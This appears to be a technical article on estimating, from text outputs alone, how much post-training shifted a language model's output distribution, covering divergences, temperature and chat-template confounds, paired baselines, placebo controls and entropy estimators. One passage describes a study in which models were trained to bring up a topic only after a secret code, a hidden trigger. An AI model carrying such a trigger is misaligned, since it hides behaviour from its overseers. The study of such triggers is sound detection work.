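# Measuring how far post-training has moved a language model's outputs, without access to its weights

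## What post-training changes and what an outsider can observe

In pretraining, a developer fits a language model to a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns it into a tuned model, which answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. The two models usually share an architecture and a vocabulary but differ in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer who has both sets of weights can compare the models directly. An outsider normally has only the text a model returns, sometimes with a few probabilities, and has to estimate from that how far post-training has moved the model and in what way.

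### From probabilities to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any preceding text, it computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, which form the next-token distribution. The serving software draws one token from this distribution and appends it to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the longer text. A single draw can change the next distribution considerably. In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) give the example of a sentence that begins "The sun", where "also" is an unlikely next word, but once it has been drawn, "rises" becomes likely because of the novel *The Sun Also Rises*.

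Temperature, written T, is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. With zᵢ for the logit of token i, the probability of drawing that token is

p(i, T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1 at temperature T = 1, the probabilities become 0.988 and 0.012 at T = 0.5, and 0.75 and 0.25 at T = 2. Because these outputs differ even though the weights are the same, a comparison of two models needs matched settings. Many services also truncate the distribution. For example, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9, drops the rest and rescales what remains, which would leave only "Yes" at T = 1.

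The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. If "also" has probability 0.02 after "The sun", and "rises" has probability 0.6 after "The sun also", then the continuation "also rises" has probability 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012. The output distribution gives the probability of every possible response to a prompt under fixed sampling settings.

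### What the training stages do to these probabilities

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example responses and adjusts the weights so that the model gives each token in them a higher probability. Because the probabilities at each position sum to one, the combined probability of the other tokens falls by the same amount. In preference training, people or another model pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a scoring procedure gives each a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scorer may be a second model fitted to human comparisons or a program that checks answers to math problems.

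Developers often add a penalty to reinforcement learning for moving too far from the starting model, and the mathematics of that case shows what kind of change to expect. If P(y) is the starting probability of response y, r(y) its reward and β the weight of the penalty, the best attainable distribution is

Q(y) = P(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Take two responses that start at 0.5 each, with rewards of 1 and 0. With β = 1 the rewarded response rises to 0.73, and with β = 0.5 to 0.88. Training reweights responses that the starting model could already produce, and a response with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. Actual training only approximates this optimum. The penalty is itself a measure of distance between two output distributions (the KL divergence, defined below), so developers can monitor it as training runs, though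 they usually measure from the model as it stood before that stage and not from the base model.

Post-training also changes responses to prompts outside the training data. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that fine-tuning typically changes all the weights. Fine-tuning in one domain can alter responses in others.

### The quantity one would compute with full access

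Let Pₓ be the base model's output distribution for prompt x and Qₓ the tuned model's. Someone with full access would choose a divergence D, a function that gives zero for identical distributions and a larger number for more different ones, and average it over a stated set of n prompts:

D̄ = (1/n) · Σₓ D(Pₓ, Qₓ).

D depends on the mix of prompts, so the prompt set is part of its definition. If D is 0.02 on arithmetic questions and 0.9 on requests for advice, an even mixture gives 0.46, and a mixture with nine arithmetic questions to each request for advice gives 0.108. Chauvin and colleagues count two services as the same only if their response distributions agree on every prompt. Testing a finite set of prompts cannot confirm that two services meet this strict standard.

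Total variation and KL divergence are two common choices for D. Entropy often appears alongside them, but it describes a single distribution. To illustrate all three, suppose the base model answers "Yes" or "No" with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and the tuned model with (0.9, 0.1).

Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is. It is defined as H(P) = −Σ P ln P, in nats. The base model's entropy is ln 2 = 0.693 and the tuned model's is 0.325. The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of options, 2 for the base model and about 1.38 for the tuned one.

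Total variation is half the summed absolute difference, ½ Σ |P − Q|, which here is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no response. If a coin toss decides which model answers, a total variation of 0.4 means that the best possible guesser, shown one answer, names the right model with probability (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7.

KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q), with the average taken under the first distribution. If the base model gives two outputs probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and the tuned model gives them (0.9, 0.1), the divergence from base to tuned is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511 nats. In the other direction it is 0.368, so a reported figure should state its direction. The divergence is infinite if the second distribution gives probability zero to an output that the first allows.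 Top-p truncation at 0.9 turns the tuned model's (0.9, 0.1) into (1, 0), which makes the base-to-tuned divergence infinite but raises total variation only from 0.4 to 0.5.

A divergence figure also needs a unit, either one token or a whole response. If a response consists of ten independent choices, each with the probabilities above, the KL divergence adds up to 5.11 nats. Total variation, which cannot exceed 1, rises from 0.4 to about 0.88. Two models that differ moderately at each token can therefore be almost fully distinguishable from one long response.

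Full access to the weights does not make the calculation exact either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, too many to sum over. But with the weights, one can compute the probability of any particular response y under the base model, P(y), and the post-trained model, Q(y). Averaging ln P(y) − ln Q(y) over responses sampled from the base model estimates KL divergence, and averaging the larger of 0 and 1 − Q(y)/P(y) over the same samples estimates total variation. Someone who has only sampled text knows neither P(y) nor Q(y).

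### Three questions inside "how much has it changed"

Asking how much post-training has changed a model can mean asking whether its outputs have changed at all, how far their distribution has moved, or whether that distribution has become narrower. A distribution can move far without becoming narrower, so answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

Suppose that post-training moves the probabilities of two answers from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.51, 0.49). The total variation distance is 0.01, which hardly any user would notice. Yet with roughly 39,000 answers from each model, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the difference four times out of five. Detection depends on the number of samples as well as the size of the change, so a very small p-value does not show that the shift is large. Chauvin and colleagues tracked log-probabilities over time and detected changes as small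 as one step of fine-tuning.

Now suppose the answer probabilities move from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). Total variation is 0.8 and KL divergence is 1.76 nats, both large, but the entropy is 0.325 nats before and after. Anyone who tracked only entropy would miss that the model had reversed its answer. A fall in entropy does prove that the distribution has changed, since identical distributions have identical entropy, but it doesn't show which responses became more likely and which became less likely.

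### Levels of access

How well an outsider can answer each question depends on what the service returns. With the weights, the measurer can compute any probability. With text and top-k lists, the measurer sees the sampled tokens and, at each position, the k most likely tokens with their log-probabilities (the logarithms of their probabilities at T = 1). With text alone, the measurer has only prompts and sampled responses. The table gives the usual measure for each combination of question and access.

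| | Weights | Text and top-k lists | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anything changed? | Compare probabilities directly | Test for a shift in the listed log-probabilities | Two-sample test on paired outputs |
| How far has it moved? | Total variation or KL divergence | Overlap between the two models' lists | Total variation from observed frequencies of short answers; embedding displacement |
| Has it become narrower? | Difference in entropy | Dispersion of the listed alternatives; bounds on entropy | Entropy from repeated samples at one position; average distance between responses to one prompt |

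Paired outputs are the base and tuned models' responses to the same prompts under matched settings. To measure embedding displacement, an outsider uses a separate model to turn each response into a vector, then takes the distance between the two models' average vectors. That distance has no natural scale, so the outsider compares it with the distances between responses and their paraphrases.

Measuring with less access takes more samples. A top-k list gives up to 20 probabilities in one request, while text-only access gives one sampled token, so the measurer has to repeat the request to estimate how often each token comes up. Radvand and colleagues tried both exact probabilities and samples on a related problem, deciding whether a given model wrote a given text. In most settings, their test did nearly as well with 1,000 samples as with exact probabilities, though some settings may need more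 samples.

### What services return in late 2026

The best count of top-k lists is from 2025, when Chauvin and colleagues tested all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" and requested one token. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities on request. Fireworks AI and Azure gave 5 entries per position, xAI gave 8, and the other providers gave 20. The 164 included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models (those with published weights) from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families. The percentage doesn't account for how much each endpoint is used, so it is a poor guide to how often a measurer will find lists for the model they want to study.

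Lists of log-probabilities have since become harder to get from closed models, mainly because of reasoning models, which write out working before the visible answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, a request can ask for log-probabilities or set its own temperature only when the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack it, so they return no log-probabilities and the measurer cannot choose their temperature. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which OpenAI's *Changelog* dates to 17 November, have their own migration guide. Even where a list is available, switching reasoning off changes what is measured, because with reasoning on, the distribution of visible answers is an average over all the workings the model might have written.

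Requests can also fail even when the documentation permits them. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested earlier models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave server errors when users requested two or more. A later post reports that GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20 and that GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

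Google's support for log-probabilities has been similarly uneven. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. In a later forum thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that requests to the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day but now failed with a message that the model did not support the feature. Another user, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reported getting no log-probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash but still getting them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are individual reports and may describe faults that Google has since fixed. According to Radvand and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude API does not expose token log-probabilities, but Cohere's Chat API does.

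Base models are scarcer still. OpenAI long sold two, davinci-002 and babbage-002, through its older Completions interface. OpenAI's *davinci-002* describes them as models without instruction training. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave their shutdown date as 28 September 2026, and by mid-November they had dropped off OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. By 2023 OpenAI had no plans to release new models through that interface, so an outsider probably has no OpenAI base model left to sample. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, from the series that returned lists in the 2025 count, retire on 14 January 2027.

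Some open-weight models are available in matched pairs of a base model and its tuned version. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) uses several, including Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-13B-Chat. Anyone with enough hardware can compute probabilities for both models in such a pair, so researchers can use these pairs to check a text-only proxy against the quantity it stands for. If the developer of a closed model has never released its base, no method in the table can recover the distance from base to tuned, but an outsider can still compare one tuned version with the next.

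## Pairing the outputs of the two models and ruling out other causes

A base model and its tuned version can give different outputs because post-training changed the weights, or because the measurer sampled the two models differently. A paired design holds everything except the weights fixed. The measurer sends the same prompts to both models under the same settings, collects the same number of responses from each, computes the difference for each prompt, and then averages those differences.

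Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, made this kind of comparison on Olmo 3, an open-weight family whose developer released the weights after every stage of post-training. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, including the base, on 15 tasks, sampling 16 responses per prompt from each version at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. They measured diversity mainly by the average embedding distance between responses to the same prompt.

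The measurer also has to pair the tuned model with the right starting point. Olmo 3 has a Think line, which reasons before answering, and an Instruct line, which answers directly. After supervised fine-tuning, Think kept 38% of the base model's diversity and Instruct kept 62%. Instruct was therefore less diverse than the base model, but its fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, so that step raised diversity. An early dispute over mode collapse (tuned models repeating a few answers) depended partly on a comparison with the wrong base model.

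### What has to match

Both models should receive identical prompts, down to the spacing. The system prompt, which is text an operator places before the user's message, should also be the same for both models or absent from both. If only the tuned model receives an instruction to be helpful, the measured effect of post-training will include the effect of that instruction.

Length limits matter because a tuned model learns to end its response, while a base model often runs on until it reaches the limit. If the measurer cuts both models' responses after the same number of tokens, the total variation between the shortened responses cannot exceed that between the full ones, because identical responses stay identical when cut. A shared limit can still understate the change by removing the parts where responses differ. With unequal limits, even an unchanged model would appear to have changed.

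Response length can also affect a diversity score. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that length did not explain their results, because tasks with similar response lengths had very different diversity. Responses to GSM8K, a set of school math problems, averaged 137 words and had a diversity score of 0.128, while responses to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, averaged 142 words and had a score of 0.262. These figures are averages over all 13 models, so they don't show whether length explains part of the gap between base and tuned models on a single task.

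A base model and its tuned version normally share a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, but two product releases may not. Suppose the entropy of a model's distribution over one-sentence answers is 60 nats. That is 1.2 nats per token if the answers average 50 tokens, but 1.5 if another tokeniser cuts the same answers into 40. The distribution over sentences is the same, so comparisons across tokenisers should use whole responses or characters as the unit. With reasoning models, the measurer also has to decide whether the written working counts as output. Karouzos and colleagues removed it and compared only final answers.

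### The temperature confound

Someone who samples the base model at temperature T = 1 and the tuned model at T = 0.6 will find narrower outputs from the tuned model even if post-training did nothing. Sampling at temperature T is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Suppose both models give three answers probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). At T = 0.6 the power is 1.67, which turns them into 0.427, 0.134 and 0.022. Dividing by their sum, 0.583, gives about (0.73, 0.23, 0.04). Entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.69 nats, and the total variation distance from the original distribution is 0.13.

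Truncation can add to the effect. At T = 1, top-p = 0.95 keeps all three answers, because the probabilities of the first two add up to only 0.90. If the software applies temperature before top-p, the first two add up to 0.96 at T = 0.6, so top-p removes the third and entropy falls to 0.55 nats.

Even when both models are sampled at the same temperature, the measured difference between them depends on that temperature. If the base model gives two answers probabilities of (0.6, 0.4) and the tuned model gives them (0.8, 0.2), total variation is 0.20 at T = 1 and 0.25 at T = 0.5. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, it is 0. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a difference, turning the tiny gap between (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) into a total variation of 1. T = 1 without truncation is the natural choice for studying the distribution that the weights define. *Adding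 Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model evaluation, advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variance.

Matched settings may suit one model better than the other. The recommended settings for the Olmo 3 base model are T = 1.0 and top-p = 0.7. Karouzos and colleagues used a lower temperature and a higher top-p, and found that this reduced the base model's diversity by 11% on average, much less than the 62% drop from the base to the fine-tuned Think model. The effect varied by task, from a 32% fall on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, to a 10% rise on summaries of news articles. Because a lower temperature narrows the outputs and a higher top-p widens them, the temperature change alone may have reduced diversity by more than 11%.

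Some services fix the temperature, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra. If the hidden temperature changes between versions, an outsider cannot distinguish its effect from a narrowing of outputs caused by training.

### The chat template

A chat template is the fixed markup that separates the user's message from the model's reply. Tuned models are trained to take input in this format, but a base model may have had no training on it. The measurer can choose between two designs, which estimate different things.

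In the same-text design, both models receive exactly the same characters, either with the template or without it. This isolates the effect of the changed weights on that input, but one of the models is working in an unfamiliar format. In the native-format design, the tuned model receives the template and the base model receives plain text, perhaps a document that an answer would naturally continue. This estimates the combined effect of the new weights and the new format, which is closer to what users experience. For an average score such as accuracy or diversity, the combined effect splits into two parts:

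native-format change = (tuned, plain − base, plain) + (tuned, template − tuned, plain).

The template's effect can be large. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) sampled five tuned models with and without their templates on nine tasks, at T = 1.0 and top-p = 0.9. Diversity was higher without the template in 41 of the 45 model-task combinations. Entropy over the first 50 tokens of responses to 128 instructions was also lower with the template. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed short stories from the ROCStories collection, the average embedding distance between responses was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. The weights were the same in both conditions, so a native-format comparison would include this gap in the measured effect of post-training.

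When Yun and colleagues replaced the template's special tokens with plain labels such as "user" and "assistant", the outputs were still much less diverse than with the bare instruction, so such labels are not a neutral compromise between the two formats.

In a separate experiment, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and tested it and its base model in both formats. The table gives the scores as percentages.

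| Benchmark | Base model | Tuned, with template | Tuned, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 26.2 | 39.4 | 23.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 18.0 | 30.9 | 16.5 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 9.2 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| WSC273 (resolving pronouns) | 81.7 | 74.0 | 79.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 54.1 | 48.7 | 48.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 25.6 | 16.5 | 30.5 |

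On the first three benchmarks, the tuned model scored close to the base without the template. Fine-tuning added 13 points in math in the format it was meant for, but someone who tested only in plain text might conclude that it had done almost nothing. On MMLU the loss was the same in either format. Two models with similar scores can still have different output distributions, since both can get a quarter of the problems right and give quite different answers.

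Sending the template to both models has the opposite problem, because a template also changes what a base model does. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gives base models the same prompts as their reinforcement-trained versions to keep the comparison fair, and one of these prompts is a full chat template with a system message. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested base models with two templates and with none, and the Llama and DeepSeek models became better at answering questions with a suitable template. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate without one, which the paper takes as a sign that it is a nearly pure base model. If a base model readily answers questions without a template, its pretraining data may have included questions with answers, in which case comparing the pair understates the total effect of training on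 instructions.

If the measurer controls the format, it is best to sample both models in both formats. Comparing the four sets of outputs shows how much the difference in weights changes the outputs in each format, and how much the format itself changes them.

### The same-model baseline

A distance computed from samples is rarely zero, even between two sets of samples from the same unchanged model. Suppose the model chooses among ten equally likely answers, and we draw two sets of 100 responses. The plug-in estimate of total variation, which treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, will average about 0.17. With two equally likely answers it averages 0.06, and with a hundred it averages 0.52. An estimate of 0.5 between a base and a tuned model could reflect a large change or none, depending on how many different answers there are.

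The same-model baseline measures this. The measurer draws two independent sets of samples from the base model, computes the same distance between them, and repeats this for the tuned model. Both baselines are needed because the model with more varied outputs has the higher one. Sample sizes should equal those in the real comparison, and interleaving the requests to both models lets the baseline include random variation in how the service computes its probabilities. A permutation test can turn the comparison with the baseline into a p-value. Subtracting the baseline gives only a rough correction. If the probabilities of two answers go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), the plug-in estimate from 100 responses per model averages about 0.40, which is the true value, so subtracting a baseline of 0.06 would make it too low.

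*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines this kind of null test with a paired design. It adapts both from an instrument by Kaplan (2026), which also included positive controls, known changes that a working measurement should detect. The drift paper also keeps Kaplan's equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is smaller than a bound the measurer fixed in advance. Without such a test, a result indistinguishable from the baseline may only mean that the sample was too small.

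### Why error bars must cover the prompts

The same-model baseline accounts for randomness in the responses, but the choice of prompts is random too. Let σₚ be the standard deviation of the true difference across prompts and σₛ the standard deviation of a single paired difference around its prompt's own average. With n prompts and m response pairs for each, the standard error of the average difference is

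SE = √[(σₚ² + σₛ²/m)/n].

With 50 prompts, 20 pairs per prompt, σₚ = 0.2 and σₛ = 0.5, the standard error is 0.032. Treating the 1,000 pairs as independent would give 0.017, about half the correct value. Ten times as many responses per prompt would reduce the standard error only to 0.029, while twice as many prompts would reduce it to 0.023. Treating pairs as independent seems to be a common mistake. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

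The bootstrap avoids it by resampling whole prompts. The measurer draws 50 prompts at random, with replacement, from the original 50, keeps all of both models' responses to each, and recomputes the average difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Because the responses stay with their prompts, the interval covers variation both between prompts and between responses to the same prompt. Resampling the responses alone would give an interval valid only for these 50 prompts. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, resamples whole prompts when a question has several responses. If the prompts include paraphrases of one question, these should also stay together, as in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*.

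Taking the difference between the models on each prompt also makes the estimate more precise. If each model's average score on a prompt has a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.8, 50 prompts give a standard error of 0.027 for the paired difference. Comparing the two averages as if they came from separate sets of prompts would give 0.060.

Error bars don't account for kinds of prompts missing from the set. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to bring up a particular topic only when a message began with a secret code. A second model tried to guess the topic from the answers to 20 ordinary questions. Its guesses averaged 1.38 on a five-point scale, and were far more accurate when the code was added to the same questions. Using more ordinary prompts would have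 made the estimate more precise but still missed the change.

### The placebo control

A well-matched comparison can show that training changed a behaviour without showing that the content of the training data caused the change, because any further training changes the weights and may have side effects. A placebo control is a copy of the starting model that goes through the same training procedure on unrelated data. If the target model and the placebo change in the same way, the content of the target's data probably did not cause the change.

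In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) used a placebo model to rule out other causes, with access only to the models' text. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the target, on bad medical advice and another, the placebo, on creative writing. The original model and both copies responded to 93 urgent medical scenarios under greedy decoding, and a keyword search counted how often each recommended urgent care. The rate was 46.2% for the original model, 2.2% for the target and 48.4% for the placebo. Since the placebo's rate barely changed, the target's 44-point fall is specific to the medical data.

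Ciaperoni and colleagues then added the words "but it's probably something serious" to each scenario. This made the starting model recommend urgent care more often, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 17.2 points for the increase, but raised the target's rate only from 2.2% to 3.2%. The placebo's rate rose by only about 4.3 points, which was not significant either. The target's increase minus the placebo's was −3.2 points, with an interval of −12.9 to 7.5. They conclude that the lower sensitivity to the wording is not specific to the medical tuning. Without the placebo, one might have attributed it to the bad advice.

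The data support the weaker conclusion that the experiment found no specific effect. The interval extends beyond the 10 points that the paper elsewhere uses as its threshold for a behavioural shift, so a sizeable effect remains possible. The target's very low starting rate also complicates the comparison. If the added words multiplied the odds of an urgent-care recommendation by 1.5 in every model, the starting model's rate would rise from 46.2% to 56.3%, but the target's would rise only from 2.2% to 3.3%. The observed changes were close to these, so the target may have lost no sensitivity when measured in odds.

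The choice of placebo determines what the contrast isolates. In another experiment, on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the placebo was tuned on correct medical advice. The urgent-care rate was 29.0% before tuning, 10.8% in the target and 36.6% in the placebo, a contrast of −25.8 points with an interval of −37.6 to −14.0. Because both copies were tuned on medical advice, this contrast isolates the effect of the advice's quality. With the creative-writing placebo, the contrast combines the effects of subject and quality.

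Both starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the results concern a later round of tuning, not the step from base to tuned model. For that step, a placebo might be the same base model trained further on ordinary documents. An outsider can make this placebo only with open weights or a service that fine-tunes that model. Measuring the total distance between base and tuned model doesn't require a placebo, because that distance includes the side effects of training.

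### When the base model is unavailable

An earlier tuned release is often the easiest substitute to sample. Comparing the new release with it shows what changed between the two, but misses any effect of post-training that they share. If the base model gave an answer with probability 0.5 and both releases give it with probability 0.9, the difference between releases is zero. The new release may also have a different base, and then the comparison mixes the effects of pretraining and post-training. If the two releases do share a base and are 0.4 apart in total variation, their distances to the base must add up to at least 0.4, so at least one of them is 0.2 or more from the base, though the calculation does not show which one.

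An open relative is a base model from another family, or an older open model from the same developer. A direct comparison between a closed tuned model and an open relative can't separate the effects of post-training from those of size, architecture and pretraining data. The measurer can instead compare the relative with its own tuned version and treat the result as a typical figure, but such figures vary widely, even among models tuned from the same base. In the Olmo 3 experiments of Karouzos and colleagues, the finished Think and Instruct models kept 38% and 34% of their shared base model's diversity, while models that went straight from that base to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average.

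The remaining option is to ask the tuned model to continue a document, in the hope that it will behave like its base. This holds pretraining fixed, but the weights still contain the changes made by post-training, so the comparison misses any change that appears in both chat and document continuation. Benchmark results from Yun and colleagues suggest that the imitation is uneven. Without its chat template, their tuned model scored close to the base on math, 5 points below it on MMLU and 5 points above it on programming. They used bare instructions rather than unfinished documents, so a real continuation prompt might imitate the base better or worse. Many hosted services also insert the chat template themselves, so the model receives the document as a user's message, and the measurer cannot remove the template.

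## Estimating next-token entropy at a chosen position from repeated samples

Someone who sees only a model's text output can estimate the entropy of its next-token distribution at a chosen position by sending the same request many times and calculating the entropy from the token frequencies. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. If the base and tuned models both receive the same text, the difference between their entropies shows whether post-training has narrowed or widened the distribution at that position.

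The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the preceding text, meaning the prompt and any opening of the response, and keep it identical in every request.
2. Request one token, n times, at T = 1 and without truncation if the service allows it. The draws must be independent, so the measurer should avoid fixed random seeds and cached responses.
3. Count how often each token appears.
4. Compute the plug-in entropy, Ĥ = −Σ p̂ ln p̂, where p̂ is a token's count divided by n.
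5. Correct the result, which is too low on average.

Suppose 20 draws after "The best pet is a" give "dog" 11 times, "cat" 5 times, "rabbit" twice, and "parrot" and "fish" once each. The frequencies are 0.55, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and the plug-in entropy is 1.205 nats, or about 3.3 effective options. A list of the top-k probabilities would bound the entropy without repeated draws.

### Holding the preceding text fixed

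The first token of a response is the easiest position to sample because only the prompt comes before it. To sample a later position, the user needs the model to continue from a particular opening. Plain completion interfaces and some chat services allow this through prefilling, in which the user writes the start of the response and the model continues from the last character.

Without prefilling, the measurer can sample responses and keep only those that begin with the wanted text. The next tokens in those responses are draws from the distribution after that opening, but the number of requests needed rises quickly with the opening's length. If the opening has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8, about one response in nine begins with it, so 20 usable draws take about 186 requests. Thirty tokens would take about 16,000. An opening that is common in the tuned model's responses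 may also be very rare in the base model's.

An easier alternative is to paste the opening into the user's message and ask the model to continue it, but this changes the text before the chosen position. The model is then predicting its reply to a request, and may start by repeating the opening or commenting on it. If there is no better option, both models should receive the same longer prompt, and the result applies only to that prompt.

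With a reasoning model, repeated sampling can't separate uncertainty at the visible position from variation in the hidden reasoning before it. Suppose the hidden reasoning makes "yes" certain in half of requests and "no" certain in the other half. The next-token entropy after any one piece of reasoning is zero, but the entropy measured over repeated requests is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. The entropy of such a mixture is never lower than the average entropy after each piece of reasoning.

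### Tokens, words and characters

Token entropies are comparable only between models that share a tokeniser. Suppose two models each answer a question with 17, 18 or 25, each with probability 1/3. If the first model's tokeniser treats each number as one token, the entropy of its first token is ln 3 = 1.10 nats. If the second model's tokeniser splits numbers into digits, its first token is "1" with probability 2/3 and "2" with probability 1/3, and the entropy is 0.64 nats.

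Counting characters or words instead of tokens avoids the problem. The measurer can compare the first character of each response, or request several tokens and cut the text at the first space or punctuation mark to get the first word. Characters work in any language but lose detail, since "dog" and "dolphin" both count as "d", so the entropy of the first character can never exceed that of the first word.

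The fixed text should also end where a token would normally end. Many vocabularies attach a space to the word that follows it, so a prompt that ends with a space gives the model a token sequence that was rare in training.

### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

If a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, two draws will agree half the time, giving a plug-in entropy of 0. The other half of the time they will differ, giving 0.693 nats, the true value. The estimate averages 0.347 nats, below the true value, because some samples underestimate the entropy and none can overestimate it.

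Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, show that for any distribution, the entropy computed from observed frequencies is on average at most the true entropy. The observed frequencies equal the true probabilities on average, but entropy is a concave function of them, and by Jensen's inequality the average of a concave function is at most its value at the average.

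A Taylor expansion gives the approximate size of the bias. The first-order term averages to zero because each token's sampled frequency equals its true probability p on average. The second derivative of −p ln p is −1/p, and the variance of the frequency over n samples is p(1−p)/n. The second-order term for one token is half their product, −(1−p)/(2n), and summing over K possible tokens gives −(K−1)/(2n).

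The plug-in estimate's downward bias grows with the number of options, so it is usually larger for the base model, and the estimated drop in entropy is then too small. If the base model chooses among ten equally likely tokens and the tuned model between two, entropy falls from 2.30 to 0.69 nats, a drop of 1.61. With 20 draws from each model, the plug-in estimates average 2.04 and 0.67, a drop of 1.38.

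Unequal sample sizes can make two models' entropy estimates differ even when their true entropies are equal. For the model with ten equally likely tokens, the estimate averages 2.04 nats from 20 draws and 2.26 from 100. *Measuring Grammatical Diversity from Small Corpora* (Moscoso del Prado Martín, 2024) describes the same problem in research on human speech. Young children and older men tend to talk less, so their samples are smaller, and an uncorrected entropy estimate reflects how much they said as well as their grammatical diversity. Using the same n for both models removes this effect, but not the one in the previous paragraph.

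### Correcting the estimate

The Miller–Madow correction adds the approximate bias back:

Ĥ_MM = Ĥ + (K − 1)/2n.

For the pet example, K = 5 and n = 20, so the correction is 4/40 = 0.1 and the estimate rises to 1.305 nats. K is the number of tokens that could appear, which the measurer doesn't know. Setting K to the whole vocabulary size of 100,000 would add 2,500 nats, but the entropy can't exceed 11.5. The measurer therefore uses the number of different tokens in the sample, which makes the correction somewhat too small. With ten equally likely tokens and 20 draws, the correction raises the average estimate from 2.04 to 2.24 nats, still below the true entropy of 2.30.

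Another approach is to estimate how much probability belongs to tokens that never appeared. If f₁ is the number of tokens that appeared exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of coverage is

Ĉ = 1 − f₁/n.

Coverage is the total probability of the distinct tokens that appear in the sample. In the pet example, "parrot" and "fish" appeared once each, so the estimated coverage is Ĉ = 1 − 2/20 = 0.9, and the next draw has about a 10% chance of being a new animal.

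The Chao–Shen estimator uses this figure in two steps. It multiplies every observed frequency by Ĉ, which leaves room for the unseen tokens. It then divides each token's contribution to the entropy by the probability that such a token would appear at least once in n draws:

Ĥ_CS = −Σ Ĉp̂ ln(Ĉp̂) / [1 − (1 − Ĉp̂)ⁿ].

The division gives extra weight to rare tokens because each one in the sample is taken to represent similar tokens that were never drawn.

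| Token | Count | Plug-in contribution | Frequency × 0.9 | Chance of appearing in 20 draws | Chao–Shen contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 11 | 0.329 | 0.495 | 1.000 | 0.348 |
| cat | 5 | 0.347 | 0.225 | 0.994 | 0.338 |
| rabbit | 2 | 0.230 | 0.090 | 0.848 | 0.255 |
| parrot | 1 | 0.150 | 0.045 | 0.602 | 0.232 |
| fish | 1 | 0.150 | 0.045 | 0.602 | 0.232 |
| Total | 20 | 1.205 | 0.900 | | 1.405 |

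Most of the increase comes from the two animals that appeared once. If every draw gives a different token, Ĉ is zero and the formula is undefined, so Arora and colleagues set f₁ to n − 1 in that case.

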